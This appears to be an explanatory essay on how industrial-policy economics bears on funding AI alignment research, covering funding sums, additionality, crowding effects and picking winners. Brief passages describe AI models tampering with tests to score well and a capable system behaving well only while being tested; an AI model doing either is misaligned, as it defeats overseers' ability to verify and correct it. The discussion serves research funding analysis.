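# Industrial policy lessons for funding AI alignment research

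## The choice a funder faces

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it without knowing which lines of work will succeed. Economists have debated a similar problem for decades under the name of industrial policy, which is government action meant to change which industries or technologies an economy develops. In both cases, funders can back a few candidates heavily, back many lightly, or pay for things that all the candidates need.

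Suppose a public body has £80 million (about $107 million at the exchange rate of late October 2026) to spend on alignment research over three years, or roughly £27 million a year. It could make specific technical bets, for instance by giving £30 million to one team with one method. It could spread the money over a broad portfolio of smaller grants. Or it could buy enabling infrastructure, meaning inputs that many research teams use, such as computing power, access to AI models, datasets, software and training. The funder will probably do some of each, so it must decide how to divide the money, since £10 million spent on chips can't also be used to pay researchers.

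### What alignment researchers work on

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model's outputs score well on some measure. The problem starts here, because developers choose the measure but not what the model learns in order to score well on it. If a company rewards a model whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests, the model may learn to write good software, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, which scores just as well. In today's coding tools, such tampering is mostly a nuisance. Alignment researchers worry about much more capable systems that work for long stretches with little supervision, and whose learned aims differ from what anyone intended and are hard to see or correct.

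"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment" and also covers, for example, stopping people from using a model to design a pathogen. The difference matters to a funder because most published budgets are for safety or something even broader.

A research direction is a line of work with its own methods and assumptions. These are the main ones in alignment:

- Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained model to work out how it produces its answers. If they succeed, a developer could look for an unwanted aim directly instead of guessing at it from behaviour.
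- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. In one well-known proposal, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.
- Learning theory is the mathematics of what a training process produces. Its alignment branch asks when a system that behaved well in training will go on behaving well in situations it did not meet there.
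- Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The catch is that somebody has to write the specification, and "do what people intend" is not easy to put into symbols.
- Evaluation is testing: what a model can do, and what it tends to do when it has the chance. It also gives researchers in the other directions a way to find out whether their methods help.

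Funders also support AI control as a direction of its own.

These directions rest on different assumptions. Interpretability can fully succeed only if people, or tools they trust, can understand what happens inside a large model. Scalable oversight depends on judging work being easier than doing it, at least with help. Nobody knows whether either assumption holds for systems much stronger than today's, so a funder who chooses between directions is betting on an assumption as well as a team. The directions also need different resources. A theorist needs a salary, colleagues and time, while an interpretability team needs access to a large model's internals and the chips to run it. Shared computing power therefore helps some directions a great deal and others hardly at all.

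### Picking winners, neutral support and missions

A government practises industrial policy when, for example, it pays part of the cost of building wind turbine factories because it wants a wind industry. Governments can do this in several ways, and the names for three of them also apply to research.

Picking winners means backing particular firms, technologies or research directions before it is clear which will succeed. A ministry that lends one battery company the money for a factory is picking a winner. Economists mostly use the phrase as a criticism, but a government that can fund only one factory can hardly avoid doing it.

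Neutral support, which economists also call sector-neutral or horizontal, is open to all sectors or directions on the same terms. A common example is a tax credit that companies in any sector can claim for their research spending.

Mission-oriented funding starts from a stated goal and leaves the method open. A city might aim to have buses without exhaust fumes by 2035 and pay for batteries, hydrogen or overhead wires, whichever meets that goal.

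In alignment funding, picking a winner means choosing a research direction rather than an industry. The £80 million funder does this if it decides that interpretability is the most promising direction and gives it £50 million. That grant can pay for a team large enough to attempt work that no small grant would cover. But if the belief behind the direction turns out to be false, most of the money is wasted at once.

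For alignment research, the equivalent of neutral support is a call for proposals in any direction, judged on quality alone. This is less neutral than the tax credit, because somebody has to decide what counts as alignment research, and the people qualified to judge quality mostly work in one of the directions themselves. The call also favors directions that already have many researchers. It will receive no proposals in a direction nobody works on yet, and if forty groups work on evaluation and three on learning theory, it will tend to fund the two fields in roughly that ratio, whatever their merits.

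A mission needs a goal that people can recognise when they reach it. The funder might offer its money to whoever can help a non-expert catch nine out of ten errors that researchers have planted in a strong model's work. This target is clear and leaves the method open, but it is only a proxy. Anyone can tell directly whether a bus produces fumes, whereas catching planted errors is only indirect evidence that people could supervise a system far more capable than they are. A team could reach the target without making that kind of supervision any more feasible.

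The comparison with industry is loose in other ways too. A subsidised factory eventually has to sell something, and the government can learn a good deal from its sales about whether the subsidy was wise. A research direction has no customers in that sense. Its main product is knowledge, which rival directions can often use for free, so a failed direction may leave more of value behind than a failed factory does, because a well-documented dead end saves other teams from repeating the work. The boundaries between directions are also unclear. Unlike a steelworks, a researcher can switch directions in months, or describe the same project as interpretability to one funder and as oversight to another. This makes any count of money per direction rather unreliable.

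### How much money there is

Headline funding totals are a poor guide to how much money alignment research receives, because most also cover other work and several are pledges or estimates.

In October 2026, for example, the British government announced a package that Reuters, in *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), put at around £600 million. The largest part goes to biosecurity, and the rest includes cyber defence, a chip design academy and money for regional mayors. The item closest to alignment is an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), that money is for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury named no share for alignment. The institute funds alignment researchers outside government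 through its Alignment Project, but not all of the £120 million is for alignment.

The largest philanthropic sums belong to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that is equity and rights to shares, so the figure measures what the foundation might one day give.

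The OpenAI Foundation's giving started small and has grown very fast. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reported grants of $7.6 million in 2024. The filing shows about $41 million in 2025, and the $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits announced that December would account for almost all of it. In March 2026 the foundation's chair set a target of at least $1 billion over the following year, which *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor) divided among life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, with no time frame.

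The OpenAI Foundation funds alignment through its AI resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants under that programme. The grants cover biosecurity, cyber defence, AI's effects on young people, and "AI model safety", which includes alignment. Zaremba doesn't say how the money is divided. An equal split would give model safety a little over $30 million, but that is only an order-of-magnitude guess. Much larger sums go elsewhere. The foundation announced a first $100 million for life sciences in April, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced a further $125 million or more for scientific datasets. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that share another $50 million.

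Grants to individual organisations give a better sense of what alignment money buys. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports the nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would use its new commitments to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The money also pays for a governance team, fellowships and workshops. FAR.AI's backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By comparison, £80 million is about three times what Redwood or FAR.AI received.

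Stan also reports a much larger projection from September 2026, when Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and it covers giving to every kind of cause. Even a small fraction of that sum would greatly increase alignment funding, but a funder planning its next three years cannot count on it.

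Less is public about spending inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Counting their published papers does not help much. A forum commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that labs seldom publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so the papers leave out most of the research that safety work should be compared with.

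A better figure comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how labs allocate their computing power. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is self-reported, covers one week at one company, and leaves out salaries. "Safety work" is also probably broader than alignment.

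Converting the 6% into money takes some guesswork. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Six per cent of that would be $300 million a year, about eight times the annual budget of the £80 million funder. This estimate mixes two companies and two years, so it shows only the likely scale. Total spending is far larger. Reuters put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, which would use up the funder's whole budget in about three days. Anthropic's share-offering documents include plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute alone (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

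| Money | Amount | Kind of figure | Other work it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK package, October 2026 | about £600 million | government announcement | biosecurity, cyber defence, chips, regional projects | Reuters |
| AI Security Institute's part of that package | £120 million extra | government announcement | model testing, technical standards | HM Treasury |
| OpenAI Foundation, long term | $25 billion | pledge, no time frame | curing diseases, all of AI resilience | Beaty |
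| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $1 billion | approved commitments, partly paid | health, jobs, communities | TMTPost |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | over $130 million | grants being finalised | biosecurity, cyber defence, young people | Zaremba |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | over $30 million | commitments from several funders | governance, fellowships, events | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
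| New US philanthropy from AI wealth | $40 billion a year | projection | every charitable cause | Stan |
| Safety work at Anthropic | 6% of research compute, one week | company's own estimate | safety work beyond alignment | EconoTimes |

### Why the choice is hard

Like many funders, those who support alignment research must divide money under uncertainty. They also face two difficulties that most funders do not face together. Nobody can yet verify that an attempt to align much stronger systems has succeeded, and there may not be much time.

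Alignment methods are harder to verify than bridge designs. An engineer can load a scale model of a bridge until it breaks and convert the result to full size. Alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models, but they do not know which results will hold for far more capable systems. Such a system might produce work that its testers cannot judge. It might also recognise a test and behave well until the test ends, in which case the testers could not tell it from a safe system. Good results on current models are still evidence, but it is hard to say how strong.

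This removes the feedback a funder would normally use to guide its decisions. After three years, the £80 million funder will be able to check whether a method caught planted errors or whether a proof was correct, but it probably won't be able to tell which direction solved the problem.

Zaremba says societies took millennia to make fire reasonably safe and decades to do the same for electricity, but have only years for AI. When OpenAI explained its grant to the UK institute's alignment fund, it wrote that AI "may advance very quickly" and that the field needs independent teams with complementary approaches. Both statements come from organisations with a stake in AI's importance, so they warrant some skepticism. Anthropic's figures are more specific. In the July week when safety work used 6% of its research compute, AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The pace could rise further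 if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. But AI systems might also speed up alignment research, and governments or labs might agree to slow down, which Anthropic's post treats as a real possibility, so nobody can tell the funder how much time is left.

Either difficulty would be manageable alone. A funder with plenty of time could try one direction, wait for the field to judge it, and move on to the next. If it instead had a reliable test of success, it could start many projects and quickly move the money to whatever worked. With neither, it has to fund several directions at once and divide the money among them using evidence that will still be incomplete when the grants end. Doubt about which beliefs are true is a reason to spread the money, but a short deadline is a reason to concentrate it on teams that can use it now, and a reason against funding infrastructure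 that takes two of the three years to build.

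## Working out what will be funded anyway

A grant only buys additional research if the work would not have happened without it, a condition economists call additionality. If the £80 million funder gives £2 million to a project that a frontier lab was about to do itself, the world gains almost nothing. So the funder's first task is to estimate what the labs and other funders would do without its money, and to count only the research its own money would add.

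OpenAI's contribution to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is an unusually clear case. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) let the fund support more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, without creating a new programme or selection process. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, so the money probably paid for at least five or six more projects. OpenAI's money should be judged by the projects that would otherwise have fallen just below the funding line, because the fund would have paid for its best projects anyway. Another funder might have supported some of the rest.

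### Why companies do too little research, and the wrong kind

A company pays the full cost of its research but collects only part of the benefit, because rivals copy the idea and other researchers build on it. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) traces this argument to Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. It implies that companies left to themselves do too little research. The shortfall may be large, since one estimate the paper cites puts society's return on innovation at twice the innovator's own. At that ratio, a company would turn down a £1 million experiment worth £1.8 million to everyone, because its own share would be only £900,000.

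The spillovers from alignment research look especially large. If a lab learns how to keep a very capable system under control, most of the people it makes safer are not its customers.

This argument supports public money for research in general, but a funder can't use it to choose which research to pay for. A more recent paper, *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), describes two ways that competition also sends researchers in the wrong directions. Firms race towards easy projects that are worth less, and they choose difficult projects when they can keep more of the value. Patents and prizes may not help, because the right policy depends on the inventions that firms could have made but didn't.

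Hopenhayn and Squintani show that researchers can crowd into the wrong problems even when innovators receive the full value of what they discover. With figures slightly changed from theirs, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are two researchers and two open problems. Solving the popular problem is worth 3, and solving the neglected one is worth 1.5. A researcher working alone on either has a 3/8 chance of success. Two researchers on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them, which is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work.
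2. If they split up, the expected value is 3/8 × 3 plus 3/8 × 1.5, or about 1.69. If both take the popular problem it is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5. Society does better if they split up.
3. Each researcher cares about the reward, which goes to whoever gets there first. Joining a colleague on the popular problem brings an expected 0.75, half of the 1.5. Working alone on the neglected problem brings 0.56. So both work on the popular one.
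4. The researcher who joined raised the expected value of work on the popular problem by only 0.375, from 1.125 to 1.5. The other half of that researcher's 0.75 came out of the colleague's chances.

The crowding is worse when problems can be solved later. A valuable problem left unsolved this year can still be solved next year, so society has less reason to rush. An individual researcher mostly ignores this, because somebody else may well solve it first. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's two-period example, splitting researchers between problems is better by only about 2%. In a version with many problems, they roughly calculate that the best allocation gains up to about 20%, and they argue that the losses over time can be far larger.

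The result depends on teams duplicating each other's work. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that if teams never duplicated each other and could switch topics at no cost, as Bryan and Lemus assume, everyone should take the most valuable problem first, then the next. Alignment researchers duplicate work, especially when labs keep their results private. But some duplication is useful, because a second team may catch the first team's mistake. The model gives a funder reason to suspect that popular directions are overcrowded, but it doesn't measure how overcrowded they are.

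Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, tried to measure the distortion in drug development during the Covid-19 pandemic, when large potential rewards drew in many firms and pushed them towards quicker, less promising projects. They calculated that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the socially best allocation. The figure comes from a model fitted to data, since nobody observed that allocation. Still, it is a warning for a field that expects a lot of new money, which could increase the amount of research while making its direction worse.

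Long-term research may suffer in a similar way. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), who asked whether private investors neglect long-term projects. A five-year programme in learning theory is very long-term for a lab that releases a new model every few months.

### What the labs are likely to do themselves

These theories suggest that labs will pay for alignment work that makes their products usable, and less for work that is slow, theoretical or likely to produce unwelcome findings. The best test of this is now dated. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also considered how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The table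 gives their counts and briefly summarizes their view of the incentives.

| Research category | Papers | What attracts companies or puts them off |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | attracts technical staff, may lead to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | regulators increasingly require them |
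| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | remedies could make AI agents less valuable |
| Honest AI | 3 | makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | speculative, unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | may help with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | risks alarming publicity and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | hard to say who is to blame for a failure |
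| AI control | 0 | little publicity, little direct product value |

"Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Research on them is a good example of work that can produce unwelcome findings, because a company that shows how its products could become unsafe may find it harder to defend itself in court if they later do.

The counts broadly fit the theory. Human feedback alone accounts for 39% of the papers. Its best-known technique, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots much better products. But interpretability fits badly, because it had the second-most papers even though Delaney and colleagues thought it would do little for a company's reputation with customers and would help products only indirectly. Anthropic wrote most of those papers, and Delaney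 and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain them better than general incentives do. A funder therefore has to consider individual labs as well as the industry as a whole.

The categories also hide important differences. Scalable oversight falls under human feedback, the most active category. Yet Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques they could use immediately and leave aside speculative ones such as debate between models. A funder who looked only at the category's total would conclude that oversight was well covered and might miss this gap.

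The zeros should be read with similar care. DeepMind had a game theory and multi-agent research team and had published relevant work that the search missed. Companies may also keep robustness research private so that attackers can't learn from it. Paper counts also don't measure budgets, since one paper may take a few weeks and another two years and a lot of computing power.

Two newer counts measure different things from the 2024 breakdown of the labs' work, so they don't update it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025. It credits OpenAI and Anthropic with only 64 and 62 papers, after adjusting for shared authorship, but finds that researchers cite them very widely. A lab that publishes few papers on a topic may therefore still influence it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers more than 69,000 papers from ten conferences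 between 2020 and 2025. It tracks safety research by year and conference, which helps show trends in the field but not predict what a particular lab will do next.

OpenAI's own account fits the theory. In a grant announcement, it says it devotes much of its internal alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and that labs are well placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It sees a need for outsiders to do conceptual and theoretical research, including work that would still matter if today's main methods stop scaling. The announcement is partly public relations, but a lab has little obvious reason to understate its own theoretical work. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, goes further and says the labs have converged on too few approaches.

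### What other funders are likely to do

Research that the labs neglect may still be funded elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, but noted that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, was putting £59 million into one branch of it. Another funder who looked only at the labs would have overestimated the need. Funders can also withdraw money they have announced, as ARIA did when it cancelled an award, so a funder should check that a rival programme is still running.

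The total is changing quickly too. In March 2025, *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) put worldwide alignment spending at less than $400 million a year, using a broad definition and a generous margin of error. The £80 million funder's annual budget would have been about 9% of that upper bound. Its share is probably smaller now and could soon shrink a lot. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

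Pollard describes nonprofits hoping to direct some of this money to global health and animal welfare. Many Anthropic employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. For a three-year budget, the timing matters almost as much as the amount. A project with no other backer today might find three by 2028. A funder who pays for it now would then have bought a head start of a year or two, which could be valuable if AI is advancing fast but is worth less than the whole project.

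### Whether public money draws in private money

The discussion so far assumes that the labs' plans are fixed, but a grant can change them. Public money might lead companies to spend more on a topic (crowding in) or allow them to spend less (crowding out).

The best evidence of crowding in comes from defence. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, along with French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The study therefore used changes in national defence budgets, which depend on wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and which affect aerospace far more than textiles. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5% to 6%. In American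 aerospace, the paper estimates that about $3 billion of public defence research in 2002 led companies to add $1.9 billion of their own.

Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons why this might happen. Public money can pay for laboratories and skills that companies also use, produce findings that other firms build on, and help firms that have trouble borrowing. The third reason hardly applies to frontier labs, since Anthropic has just listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The second is more plausible for alignment. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues expected labs to take up AI control if outside researchers showed it was promising. A small grant for a convincing demonstration could then bring in lab spending much larger than the grant. But the defence study measured companies' total research, which could rise without changing direction, and no comparable study covers alignment.

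Crowding out is most likely when researchers are in short supply. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists responds only slowly to higher pay. When the American government spent more on research, part of the money went into higher wages, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, wages did not rise in this way for civil and mining engineers, who had little to do with defence. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, a programme estimated to produce £10 million of extra research would really produce roughly £6.7 million to £7.7 million. Higher wages also raise costs for companies that receive no public money, so those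 companies do less research.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In an early version of the defence study, Moretti and colleagues found that companies had hired more research staff, not just paid the same staff more. A large industry can train people or recruit them from neighbouring fields over several years, but a small field mostly can't do this in a few months.

Alignment probably has both situations at once. Few people have led an alignment team, and new organisations, universities and labs compete for them. Suppose a £2 million grant creates a team of eight, and three of the eight leave a lab where they were doing similar work. If the lab can't replace them, the grant has added the work of five people. The lab could lose more than the three people's own work, because senior staff also train junior ones. The move may still be worthwhile if the three leave a crowded direction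 for a neglected one. Official wage surveys don't list alignment researchers separately, so the size of the effect is a guess.

The shortage is less severe below senior level. AI agents can now run many experiments, and more money buys more of them, although somebody still has to judge which are worth running. Funders can also recruit from outside the field. The Alignment Project supports work in complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, and a cryptographer who would otherwise have worked on something else adds to the supply of researchers. The title of Romer (2001), *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, states the general choice. Another grant for hiring senior staff increases demand, while fellowships and grants to newcomers increase supply. Over three years, newcomers who already have a research career would probably increase supply faster than those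 who don't.

### Paying for work the labs could afford

One objection to public funding of alignment research is that some of it also makes AI more capable, so the funder may speed up the technology it worries about or subsidise companies that could easily pay for the work themselves. Delaney and colleagues agree that no clear line separates safety research from capabilities research. Human feedback made chatbots more useful, interpretability may help engineers design better models, and a well-built test gives developers a target.

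An additionality test deals with much of this, because labs are most likely to fund work that helps their products. If a lab would have done the work anyway, the grant has mainly wasted money and has not sped up AI by much. Projects that labs would not have done, but that still make models stronger, are more worrying. For example, a theorist might explain how neural networks learn and thereby help everyone train better ones. High additionality makes this problem worse, so a funder needs to judge harm separately and sometimes set a condition on what the team publishes.

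Funding bodies subsidise work that companies would do anyway partly because their staff like to point to successes, and projects that companies already find promising tend to succeed. Wallsten argued in *The R&D Boondoggle* that governments should at least not reward programme managers for funding what firms would do unaided, but he thought such a system would be hard to run. A simpler safeguard is to ask labs that stand to benefit to contribute money, staff or model access.

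Evaluation is an exception. Labs do a good deal of it, but they have an interest in tests that their own models pass, so their tests don't replace independent ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore saw value in outside funding for evaluations, no matter how much the labs do themselves.

### The 2026 call for multi-agent research

In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* justifies the funding on grounds of additionality, arguing that market forces will address some of the problems but that others will "fall through the gaps".

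The reasoning is plausible. People know whom to blame when a single company's model fails, but if agents from five companies together cause a market crash, each company can blame the other four, and none has much reason to pay for prevention. The empty row in the 2024 count fits this, although DeepMind's work on multi-agent systems shows that there was some research in the area.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes a funding call that covers four areas, and the money will probably add more in some than in others. Secure systems for agents' identity, reputation and commitments have obvious commercial uses, so companies may well build them anyway. There is no natural buyer for research on how large groups of agents behave, or for monitoring harm across a whole population of agents. Shared test environments fall in between, because every company would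 benefit from one but would rather someone else built it.

DeepMind's involvement suggests there is a gap, since a lab that pays outsiders probably doesn't expect to do all the work itself. But it also shows that a leading lab now cares about the topic, so the gap may already be closing. The call offered grants of either up to $300,000 or $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years, and its backers planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026. The £80 million funder could support any good proposals that just missed out, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. That would be cheaper than running a competing call, and easier to assess.

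### Scoring additionality

A rough score is enough for most decisions. For each proposal, the funder can do the following:

1. Describe the work narrowly enough that somebody could recognise a duplicate. "Debate with human judges on research-level mathematics" will do, but "scalable oversight" won't.
2. Estimate the chance that no lab will do comparable work during the grant. Consider whether the work helps a lab's reputation, its position with regulators or its products, then ask people at the labs what they haven't published. Count independent evaluation as different from a lab's own.
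3. If no lab does it, estimate the chance that no other funder will pay. Ask the applicants where else they have applied, and ask those funders. If somebody would probably pay later, give credit only for the head start.
4. Estimate how much of the team's effort would be new to alignment and how much would come from similar work elsewhere.
5. Multiply the three estimates together, then weigh the result against the value of the research and any harm it might do.

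Suppose one proposal would make coding models follow instructions more reliably. The funder might put the three figures at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.08, so each pound buys roughly 8p of additional research. A proposal from mathematicians new to the field might score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, or about 49p per pound. The coding project would have to be nearly six times as valuable to be the better grant. All these numbers are guesses, but doubling the chance that no lab does the coding work would still raise that project's return to only 17p per pound.

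The funder can later check some of its guesses by following the proposals it narrowly rejected. If half of them went ahead within two years with other funding, its estimates in the third step were probably too high.

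## What the record of industrial policy shows about picking winners

After working out which alignment research nobody else will pay for, the £80 million funder still has more candidates than money. The evidence on whether governments can pick winners is mixed, and the clearest success depended on conditions that alignment research mostly lacks. Many economists would warn the funder against choosing between candidates because they think governments are bad at picking winners, a view they formed in debates over steel mills, airliners and car factories.

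### The information and capture objections

Few economists dispute that markets neglect some valuable activities. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) argue in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a review of recent research, that the real disagreement is practical and concerns what governments know and whom they serve.

The objection about knowledge runs roughly like this:

1. Public support does good only where the market leaves a valuable activity short of money. If drug research is short of money and the ministry subsidises steel, the country gets more steel and the original problem remains.
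2. Nobody can observe the size of such a shortfall directly, even years later.
3. The firms that know most about an industry also want the subsidy, so officials can't simply take their word for it.
4. Officials will therefore often choose wrongly. A wrong choice can do worse than waste money, because it pulls workers and capital away from better uses.

Juhász and colleagues accept much of this but don't conclude that governments should avoid choosing. A government that backs several ventures can be wrong about most of them if it stops paying for the failures and the successes are large enough. They argue that the ability to "let losers go" is what matters. They add that governments are also unsure which education and health policies work, yet economists ask how to run schools and hospitals well rather than whether to have a policy at all.

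The second step is also too strong. The economist Ernest Liu showed that a planner can use records of which industries buy from which to identify where support is likely to matter most. In some economies, it is likely to matter most in industries near the start of the supply chain, such as steel, and the industries that South Korea and China chose to support fit his measure fairly well.

The other objection is that interest groups steer the choice, which economists call capture. A subsidy is worth a lot to a few firms and costs each taxpayer very little, so the firms lobby and the taxpayers mostly don't. Politicians want the firms' support and the jobs they bring. Even a ministry that knew which projects to fund would therefore come under pressure to fund others. The pressure grows once funding starts, because the project then has employees, suppliers and a local member of parliament with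 reason to defend it.

The capture objection is harder to answer. Juhász and colleagues point out that powerful insiders can exploit almost any public policy, which is true but not very reassuring. Capture also undermines their answer to the information objection. A government that doesn't know which projects will succeed is supposed to compensate by dropping the ones that fail, but recipients have a strong incentive to prevent this. Much of the case for picking winners therefore depends on whether an institution can stop funding failures, and institutions differ a lot in this ability.

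Both objections apply to alignment, where nobody can yet verify success and the best judges are often applicants too. Frontier labs, established research groups and review panels full of applicants' former colleagues can sway funding decisions, much as steel towns can sway industrial policy.

### Why older studies could not settle the argument

For decades, supporters and opponents of industrial policy relied on their favourite examples, as Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2023) describe in an earlier version of the review. Supporters pointed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while opponents pointed to Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner, to the Malaysian carmaker Proton, and to disappointing results in Latin America and Africa. Supporters replied that protected industries in Mexico, Brazil and Turkey had done well for quite some time. Opponents replied that East Asia might have grown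 even faster without industrial policy.

Researchers who compared industries within a country generally found that those with more support performed worse, even in Japan and South Korea. Juhász and colleagues use a small model to show why this finding proves very little.

In the model, an industry with no market failure grows at a rate A. A market failure of size θ, between 0 and 1, cuts growth to (1 − θ)A. A subsidy that offsets a share s of the failure raises growth again, but it has a cost that climbs faster and faster as s increases. Growth is then:

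(1 − θ(1 − s))A − cost of the subsidy

Suppose that A is 10% a year and the cost is 5s² percentage points. With these invented numbers, the best subsidy share equals θ. The table compares a government that always chooses the best subsidy with one that gives extra money to its friends.

| Government | Industry | Market failure (θ) | Subsidy (s) | Growth without subsidy | Growth with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
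| Serves the public | mild problem | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Serves the public | severe problem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Rewards friends | no connections | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Rewards friends | well connected | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.0% | 7.4% |

Under the government that serves the public, subsidies raise growth in both industries, and the larger subsidy raises it more. But under both governments, the industry with the larger subsidy grows more slowly, so a researcher who sees only the subsidies and the final growth rates would conclude that subsidies do harm in both countries. Something like this probably happened in Japan, which spent heavily on helping declining industries as well as new ones. The bias can also run the other way, since a ministry that backs industries already on the rise will seem better at picking winners than it is.

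Newer studies examine support that industries received for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade between 1806 and 1813, which shielded cotton spinners from British competition more in some French regions than in others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. Another team used European rules on which British areas could receive investment subsidies. The subsidies created jobs, but only in small firms, and had no effect on productivity.

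Juhász and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this approach, which in effect measures what would happen if a government handed out subsidies at random. A sceptic can dismiss good results by saying that real ministers give the money to their friends, and a supporter can dismiss bad ones by saying that nobody proposed random subsidies. The method can show that temporary support can build an industry, but it provides much weaker evidence on whether officials will choose the right one. The best evidence on that question comes from governments that chose deliberately.

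### South Korea's heavy industry drive

*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) studies one of the most famous attempts to pick winners. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving direct military support to its allies in the Asia-Pacific region. South Korea faced a well-armed North Korea and had no arms industry. In January 1973 its government began a drive to build up six industries: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. It steered loans to them at interest rates about five percentage points below the benchmark, cut their taxes and exempted them from many import duties. The drive ended after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979.

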